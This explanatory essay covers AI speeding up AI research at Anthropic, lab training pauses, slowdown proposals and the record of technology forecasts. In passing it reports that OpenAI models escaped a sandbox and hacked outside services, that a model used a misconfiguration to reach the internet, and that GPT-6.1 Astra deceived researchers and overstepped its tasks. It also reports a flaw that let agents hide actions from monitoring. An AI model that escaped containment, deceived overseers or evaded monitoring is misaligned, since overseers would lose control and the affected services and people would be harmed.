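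Earlier in 2026, one model could account for most of the apparent change. Anthropic had fitted a trend of 13.6 AECI points a year to its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, putting it about five months ahead. The next model, Opus 4.7, was only one point above the trend. Todd suggested that Mythos Preview might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have used an unusually large training run to get gains early that it couldn't repeat. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times as large.

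METR's data suggest that the second explanation does not hold for the whole year, because training compute did not grow faster overall. The newer unreleased models also make a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump. But there are only a few of these models, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

The choice of tasks adds another uncertainty, because AECI consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR doesn't know how far the gains extend to messier work. As with METR's time horizons, a company can improve fastest on the tasks it finds easiest to measure, so AECI could overstate broader gains. It could also understate them. METR listed evidence that AECI has sometimes understated the growth of real-world impact, and that some growth rates rose further in recent months.

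Readers can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted information an outsider would need to estimate r. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Even with this information, the answer might not be clear, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR disclosed some limits on its independence too. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that companies could deny it future access if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. None of this gives METR an obvious reason to exaggerate the acceleration, and the conclusion was awkward for Anthropic,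 whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic's pace would be 1.2 without it. In that case, AI makes the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the new pace is 1.3 or 3 instead, that factor is about 1.2 or 2.1, respectively.

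The implied change in software progress is larger. At Genewein and colleagues' growth rates, effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, 3.75-fold from compute and threefold from software. If AECI rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace requires effective compute to grow about 127-fold a year (11.25 squared). With compute still growing 3.75-fold, software efficiency would have to grow 34-fold a year, which is 3.2 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

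A 34-fold gain is large even compared with the higher published estimates of software progress. Part of the rise in AECI may therefore have come from training aimed at the kinds of task in the index. Anthropic's software progress may also have been faster than threefold to begin with, or its overall acceleration may have been less than twofold.

If these figures are right, software progress would have been about 1.4 times the old pace without AI, and AI raised it to 3.2 times, a 2.2-fold increase. If labour and compute have equal weight in research effort, researchers would have to be about 4.9 times as productive to produce that increase, because the square root of 4.9 is 2.2.

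METR had little basis for separating the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at Anthropic. According to Brinsa, the company's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Ruling out faster growth in training compute still leaves more staff, more compute for experiments and more money for training data as possible causes. All of these add research effort, as AI tools do. If they explain more than METR thinks, Anthropic's acceleration comes mainly from a larger budget and would weaken if that budget stopped growing.

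Even the part of the speedup that AI caused depends on spending. AI agents run on chips, so a company that runs more agents is buying research effort, much as it would by hiring. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whom Zvi quotes, guesses that AI companies use their own models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. A lab without spare chips couldn't get the same speedup from the same model.

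The staff mostly described AI as assisting their work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much weaker at choosing what to work on. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

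By Amdahl's law, this division of labour limits the speedup. If researchers spend 15 days of a 20-day project setting up experiments and five choosing them and interpreting the results, a better coding tool cannot shorten the project to less than five days. Further gains must come from AI that also chooses experiments well, or from running so many experiments that choosing well matters less.

### Anthropic's own estimates

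Anthropic had published lower figures before METR's report. In an August document, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, a private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

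By Zvi's account, the September technical documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the estimate of 1.7, which METR raised to 1.9 by adding unreleased models, came from the documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5. All these numbers fall within METR's range, so they are consistent with both a steady rise in the true factor and no change.

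The number 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which has two conditions, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

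Cotra's reading is reasonable if the doubling applies to overall progress and AI only has to be a plausible main cause. It fails if AI alone has to double the pace, since METR's central figures imply that AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7. The baseline is also disputable. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. The increase could be smaller when measured against the fastest sustained rate, as the policy calls for.

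METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. METR still agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks," including where it stands against its policy. That analysis could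 narrow the disagreement if it separates the effect of AI from that of hiring and experimental compute, but publishing those figures raises the same concern about helping competitors.

### Surveys, trials and code counts

Some of the largest claims about uplift come from Anthropic's staff. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, their average answer was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the results as very weak evidence.

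If the twelvefold figure were right, and labour and compute had equal weight, research effort would be about 3.5 times what it would be without AI. That is more than the 2.2-fold increase in software progress calculated above, so either staff overestimate their uplift or compute limits research more than this formula implies. People who work faster also tend to take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build a chart in ten minutes that would have taken two hours, and count that as a twelvefold gain, even though nobody would have built the chart without AI.

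Another reason for caution is that even skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since, so the trial is weak evidence of how they affect programmers' speed today.

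Repeating the experiment has become harder. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed the work where AI helped most, and METR concluded that its new estimate of how much AI helped was probably too low. The missing tasks and developers seemed to be a minority, which limits the error, but the missing developers included the most active users of AI. As the tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without them.

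Formal surveys have had problems too. METR (2026) examined one that Anthropic used in February to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because it had other evidence that the model couldn't automate the research.

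The amount of code researchers produce is easier to measure than their productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate the increase in researchers' total output. He found that coding agents alone had at least doubled it under every standard economic model he tried, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before and that the same job takes no more lines.

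A simple model shows how eight can become two. Suppose a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, with weights of one-third and two-thirds:

output = code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3).

If code rises eightfold and the other inputs stay the same, output doubles. With equal weights, it rises 2.8-fold. But if half of the new code is padding, useful code has risen only fourfold, so output rises 1.6-fold, or doubles with equal weights.

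Kwa's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption about quality, and AI tools make it easy to produce long code. He says that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. METR's central figures would require a productivity gain of almost fivefold, which lies between his minimum of twofold and the staff's estimate of twelvefold. The evidence is therefore roughly consistent, but that range is too wide to confirm much.

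### Whether the acceleration will compound

Some commentators have drawn much larger conclusions from METR's report. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Zvi says the same kind of extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without people, less than a year away. He also cites Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

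METR was more cautious but still concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration, because it had seen neither strongly diminishing returns nor a major bottleneck. It remained unsure about the bottlenecks.

A single doubling of the pace doesn't show whether the feedback sustains itself. It could happen with a high or a low r, or come from a one-time gain as researchers adopt useful tools. In the feedback model, a one-time gain would fade within a few years. If the tools' contribution grew by the same factor every year, Anthropic's progress would stay faster than before but wouldn't keep accelerating. Further acceleration would require that factor to rise each year, or other inputs to increase.

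Anthropic's polls, the least reliable evidence on uplift, suggest that it doubled in a few months, which would be more than enough to keep the pace at twice its old level. A better test would compare several successive generations of models while tracking staff, experimental compute and spending on agents. If software progress kept speeding up after allowing for growth in those inputs, the case for self-sustaining feedback would be much stronger. Anthropic has most of this information, but the public version of METR's report doesn't contain it.

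## Decisions that speed up or slow down development

AI tools can speed up research, but people still decide when to train a model and when to release it. A common objection is that the pace is effectively fixed anyway, because if one company slows down, a competitor takes its place. This argument holds only if rivals are close behind, each gains by carrying on while others slow, and nobody can check whether others keep a promise to slow. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026, which provides some evidence on each condition.

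### What the companies held back in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow work on a different, unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own safety framework required the slowdown. More interruptions followed.

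| Company and dates | Held back | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | OpenAI announced no pause in pre-training |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, late September to 1 October | Training of its most capable models | Security tests by AI agents |
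| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pre-training of its next model | Smaller-scale internal research |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August measures as a temporary slowing of "the pace of scaling". Right after the attack, the company also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then approved each use separately. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was still holding back some smaller experiments when it restarted its largest run.

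OpenAI's September pause in training began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, a restriction that has already lasted longer than the pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company intends to keep the restriction until it has adequate safeguards.

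*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI scrapped the model and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Users therefore waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new Astra than they would have with an October release.

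*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic would not begin pre-training its next model until at least January. Dario Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security for the model's weights (its parameters) and better alignment, meaning the model behaves as its developers intend. The delay was not a response to an incident. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security and is moving over 100 more employees, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). Its smaller experiments will make up for part of the delay. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

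These interruptions are too short to show up in measurements of capability. If scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise 15 points a year, two weeks of lost progress come to about 0.6 points and six weeks to about 1.7, both less than the uncertainty in one model's score. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after the August pauses, and still improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra then beat it by 5.2% on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Capability kept rising, but we can't tell how much more it would have risen without the pauses. Anthropic's delay is too recent to have affected any released model.

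The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the August pause did. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. If a training run consisted entirely of monitored inference, the same chips would do a sixth less training. With training compute growing fivefold a year, OpenAI would need about six weeks to make up the difference, three times the length of the pause.

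### How close the rivals are

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This supports the first premise but also implies that a pause can have some effect.

Suppose the leading company is L months ahead and stops for p months, while its rivals continue at their old speed. The frontier is then delayed by

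min(p, L).

A pause by the leading company can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over its closest rival. If the leader is three months ahead, a six-week pause delays the frontier by six weeks, but a one-year pause delays it by only three months, because a rival passes the leader. A pause by any other company doesn't delay the frontier at all. If all the American developers stopped together, Chinese developers would limit the delay to 6 to 12 months.

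Rivals might also slow down when the leader does, because they learn from its work. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two countries, represents this as

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The constant δ sets how quickly knowledge spreads. If the leader stops, the gap narrows and the follower has less to copy. Gan's main example assumes that a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When the model is fitted to that figure, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries, so the follower slows down as it catches up. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months in the model.

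### Whether it pays to carry on

Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in November that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters in August of a feeling of urgency to advance and to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". Both statements support the second premise, although OpenAI did not quantify the disadvantage.

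Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* (2026), but a broker recommended them on the same day and the company joined a stock index, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that slower development suits the laboratories financially, because each new model costs more than the last. Restraint can also coincide with ordinary product decisions. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", and customers have their own reasons to avoid a model with that fault.

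Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out what speed competing developers would choose if they weighed the reward for leading against a shared risk of catastrophe. The model covers a future period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three identical laboratories chooses a fixed share x of its compute for capability research. Capability F then rises at the rate

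dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK).

K is the laboratory's compute, which doubles every six months whatever the laboratory decides. φ(F) is research productivity, which rises tenfold over the period because better AI helps with the work. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed.

A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, which lowers the risk, but it also means more months of exposure to existing systems. Let V be the net reduction in cumulative risk from one more month of delay. A competing laboratory accepts the delay only if

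V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

whereas a rule that binds every laboratory and maximises their joint value would accept it if

V ≥ r.

N is the number of laboratories, here three, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future income, 0.25%. The prize for commercial leadership is a share π of the industry's final value, here a half. κ measures how much a head start helps in winning that prize. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The first condition then requires a risk reduction of about 8.3% a month, 33 times what the second requires, because a competing laboratory bears only part of the harm from the danger it adds and can win the prize by arriving first. Under a common rule, all three arrive together, so speed doesn't affect who wins.

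The table gives Gan's results, except that the 20 months is calculated here from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories compete | 18 months | 75% |
| One almost stops research, two compete | 20 months for the two | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |
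| Two laboratories in total, competing | 28 months | 53% |
| Four laboratories in total, competing | 15 months | 81% |

The second row supports the argument from competition. When one laboratory almost stops, the others reduce research from 50% to 35% of their compute but finish only two months later. A rule that applies to all three makes the period almost four times as long. The rivals slow down only because the prize is large relative to what each laboratory has at stake anyway. If it were smaller, they would speed up when another laboratory held back a little.

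The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, again from the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that laboratories would spend half their compute on research and chose κ to make that their best decision. The model estimates how much a common rule would change the speed of development, but because of these assumptions, it isn't independent evidence that competition produces that speed.

That estimate depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule cuts it to about 4%, and by the same formula the period lasts 48 months instead of 69. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed research share, because laboratories would go faster even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, though these aren't conditional on development at full speed. If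 extra time produced no safety knowledge, laboratories wouldn't slow down, whether they were competing or following a common rule.

The model also leaves out income from customers and the benefits and losses to everyone outside the laboratories. The 69 months would maximize the companies' combined value, but what is best for the public may be very different.

### Checking that others have slowed

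METR could rule out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute because it saw the company's internal records. This is evidence against the third premise, at least within one country. An evaluator with similar access could check compliance with a limit on large training runs. Small experiments are harder to monitor, and they can improve methods without a large run. METR and Redwood Research also examined OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

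Countries would need more elaborate checks. Under a plan by the AI Futures Project that Gan examines, the United States and China would declare their compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. Monitoring has to detect a secret advance early enough for the other side to respond. The time available to respond shrinks during a pause, because compute keeps growing and a cheater could reach the paused frontier sooner.

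In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. It drops below 6.9 months after 18.9 months, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. The agreement can last 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but it can't start if monitoring costs twice as much. The plan calls for a five-year pause, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or other changes. These dates depend on assumed national payoffs, but the example shows that verification can become too expensive even when it is possible.

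### The proposals and the replies

ETV Bharat reports that Amodei, in an essay on 12 September, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the competition.

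In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei called for a law because he thinks only a law can make every company comply. He would let regulators ban the training or release of models above set levels of capability until the developer has matching safeguards. He also proposed an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve its successors. At the rate Anthropic has been finishing models, that wait could keep its newest one or two out of capability research, which would directly slow AI's contribution to its own development.

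OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. It suggested measuring a model's intelligence by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the model's loss. Pachocki conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI didn't specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

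President Trump was sceptical of the calls for a slowdown, and his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down. UA.News points out that Nvidia profits from building AI infrastructure and would get fewer orders if developers trained fewer models. Anthropic has commercial interests too. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused it in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI is public.

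Competition law makes it difficult for rival AI companies to agree among themselves to slow down, because authorities could treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A common limit imposed by the government would be legally safer for the companies.

The August pauses had already made the frontier look quieter, even without an agreement. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But drivers obey the flag because officials enforce it, and AI developers had no agreement to enforce. Within a month, OpenAI had restarted its largest training run and released GPT-6 Astra.

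### Deliberate acceleration

A government could also try to speed up development with a state-funded crash programme. Gan's model gives a rough idea of what more compute could achieve, because the length of the period T, in months, depends on research compute as follows:

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83/√m.

The variable m is research compute relative to the baseline. If a laboratory stops using compute to serve customers and raises the share used for research from 50% to 95%, m is 1.9 and the period falls from 18 months to 14.6. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that the five leading American developers together had about 3.6 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If a government pooled that compute and used 95% of it for research, m would be about 6.8 and the period would last about nine months.

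A programme on this scale could halve the time if the model is right and the merged laboratories could use all the chips efficiently from the first day. They probably couldn't, because the developers use different chips and software. The programme would also leave no compute for customers, whose payments help fund the chips. And the calculation leaves out steps in the development cycle that more compute can't shorten.

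Slowing down by the same factor takes a larger change. To double the period to 36 months, laboratories would have to cut research compute to about a fifteenth of its baseline, because total compute keeps growing. That growth also makes up for much of an early pause. In the model, a six-week halt at the start of the period delays the end by about two weeks, while a halt in the last month delays it by nearly six. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days before it announced its delay. If it spends that money on chips, it can recover part of the lost time once training resumes.

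## Why forecasts based on past pace miss

Companies and governments can affect how soon new models arrive, but many AI forecasts leave out their decisions and extend a past trend. This method has a fairly good record for other technologies.

### How well trends have predicted other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested simple rules on the costs of 62 technologies, including solar panels, aluminium, beer and transistors. They picked a date in the past, fitted each rule to the data before it, and compared the forecasts with what happened next. One rule generalises Moore's law and makes cost depend only on the date, t. Another, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, makes it depend on x, the number of units ever produced:

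Moore's law: cost ∝ e^(−at)

Wright's law: cost ∝ x^(−w)

The constants a and w set how fast the cost falls. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law came close, even though it ties progress to time rather than to how much people produce. The forecasts were similar because production grew exponentially for almost every technology. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost ∝ e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a = wg.

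The two rules disagree only when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose solar panels get 10% cheaper each year while their production doubles every three years. If production started doubling every year and a half, Wright's law would predict a price drop of 19% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which rule was better. AI forecasters have the same problem, because compute grew exponentially throughout the years they measured capability.

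If the two rules agree, that is only weak evidence that a forecast is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Nagy and colleagues combined them in a rule that used both time and production. It fitted the past well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

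Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock. Nothing pulls the cost back to the old trend line after a shock, so the errors add up. If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years, relative to the squared size of a typical yearly shock, is

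(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

In the last bracket, the τ term comes from accumulating shocks and the τ²/m term from error in the estimated slope. If the slope is estimated from five yearly changes, the bracket rises from 1.2 one year ahead to 30 ten years ahead. The typical error scales with the square root of the bracket, so it grows fivefold. With 33 yearly changes, it grows about 3.6-fold over the same span.

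To check this, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data on one of 53 technologies. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts when it accounts for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. From 33 yearly changes in solar module prices, they predicted that prices would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price.

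This record makes trend forecasts look a little more accurate than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept those that had clearly improved over the whole period, which excluded nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the start of the period couldn't have known which ones would qualify. Technologies that improved quickly were also harder to predict. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by 57% in a typical year, but a typical shock moved it up or down by a factor of 2.3. METR's time horizons have grown even faster than sequencing costs fell, and METR's data cover only about seven years. Judging by other technologies, a forecast based on those data should have a very wide range.

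### Three dates from one table

METR's January 2026 results show how much the forecast depends on where the trend starts. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. The number of doublings needed to get there is

log₂(10,020/320) = 4.97.

METR's table gives three doubling times, depending on the year in which the trend begins. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 gives these dates:

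| Trend since | Doubling time | Time for 4.97 doublings | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 442 days | February 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 651 days | September 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 974 days | July 2028 |

The dates are 17 months apart, although they come from the same measurements and method. The latest trend better reflects current training methods. The longest trend includes more models, but most of them are unlike those developers build today.

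Errors in the starting level matter much less. METR's March 2026 correction would delay the dates in the table by at most one or two months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* made the same point in March 2025 with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, eight doublings would bring the horizon to one month in the autumn of 2029, about 4.8 years after o1's release.

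That trend soon proved too slow. It implied a horizon of about two and a half hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, but METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours. METR's switch to new tasks probably explains only part of the gap.

METR's paper also gives a reason why a straight line on a logarithmic chart may eventually fail. An AI system that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals always stays finite, so if such a system is possible, the trend has to bend upwards before it arrives, though the argument doesn't show when.

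### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2020, Cotra estimated when someone would be able to afford to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her median was around 2050. She based the estimate on trends in inputs and assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed about every two to three years. Later estimates usually put software progress at threefold a year, which halves the compute needed in less than eight months. Over ten years, halving it every two and a half years reduces it 16-fold, while threefold yearly progress reduces it 59,000-fold. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040.

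Cotra's assumption looks about right if it covers only core learning methods. Byrnes estimates that these become about 30% more efficient each year, which also halves the compute needed in about two and a half years. Much of the difference between the assumption and the faster overall pace may come from better data and new kinds of training, which Byrnes counts separately. A forecaster in 2020 could have extrapolated the efficiency of known methods quite accurately and still missed these other gains.

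In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median answer was 2.3% among superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) and 8.6% among experts in the field. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores. One surprising result doesn't prove that a panel is badly calibrated, since events with a probability of 2.3% do sometimes happen. But few other forecasts have known outcomes to check them against, which Sarma and colleagues name as one of the field's main weaknesses.

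Forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. Between two large surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, according to Sarma and colleagues. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. None of these dates can be checked yet. However, rewording the question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the first median moved, so the researchers are very unlikely to have based their dates on a precise trend.

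A simple trend line did better than most panels in 2025. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares four of that year's leading models with METR's original seven-month doubling time and finds that they reached the predicted task lengths one to three months early. Even at three months early, task lengths were only about 35% longer than predicted, a small error for a quantity that grows more than threefold a year. The trend line's error was much larger in 2026.

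One cause of these misses was the new training method behind reasoning models. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, when these models were new. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains that the report's leaders had to publish an interim update by October. In the meantime, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25%, and the best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, from about 10% to 25%.

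Bengio and colleagues attribute most of these gains to better reasoning rather than to larger training runs. Someone who had perfectly forecast the growth in training compute in January 2025 would therefore still have underestimated progress. Bengio and colleagues conclude that more such techniques probably remain to be discovered. That is reasonable, but past trends are little help in predicting when the next one will arrive or how much it will add.

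### AI 2027 and its updates

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI could take over AI research within two to three years. Its forecasts have been too fast or too slow, depending on the date and the measure.

In August 2025 the scenario's forecast looked much too fast. *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025) compared METR's result for GPT-5 with the accelerating curve behind the scenario. GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, while the curve reached four hours by the end of the year. On SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, the scenario's forecast was 85% by the end of August, and the best model had about 75%. tdko saw no prospect of the horizon growing eightfold that year.

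The forecast of four hours came true a few months late. Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026, on a partly different set of tasks. In August 2025 the curve would have looked almost ten times too high, but a delay of a few months is small for a forecast of this kind. When a quantity grows this fast, a small error in timing produces a large error in the value predicted for a given date.

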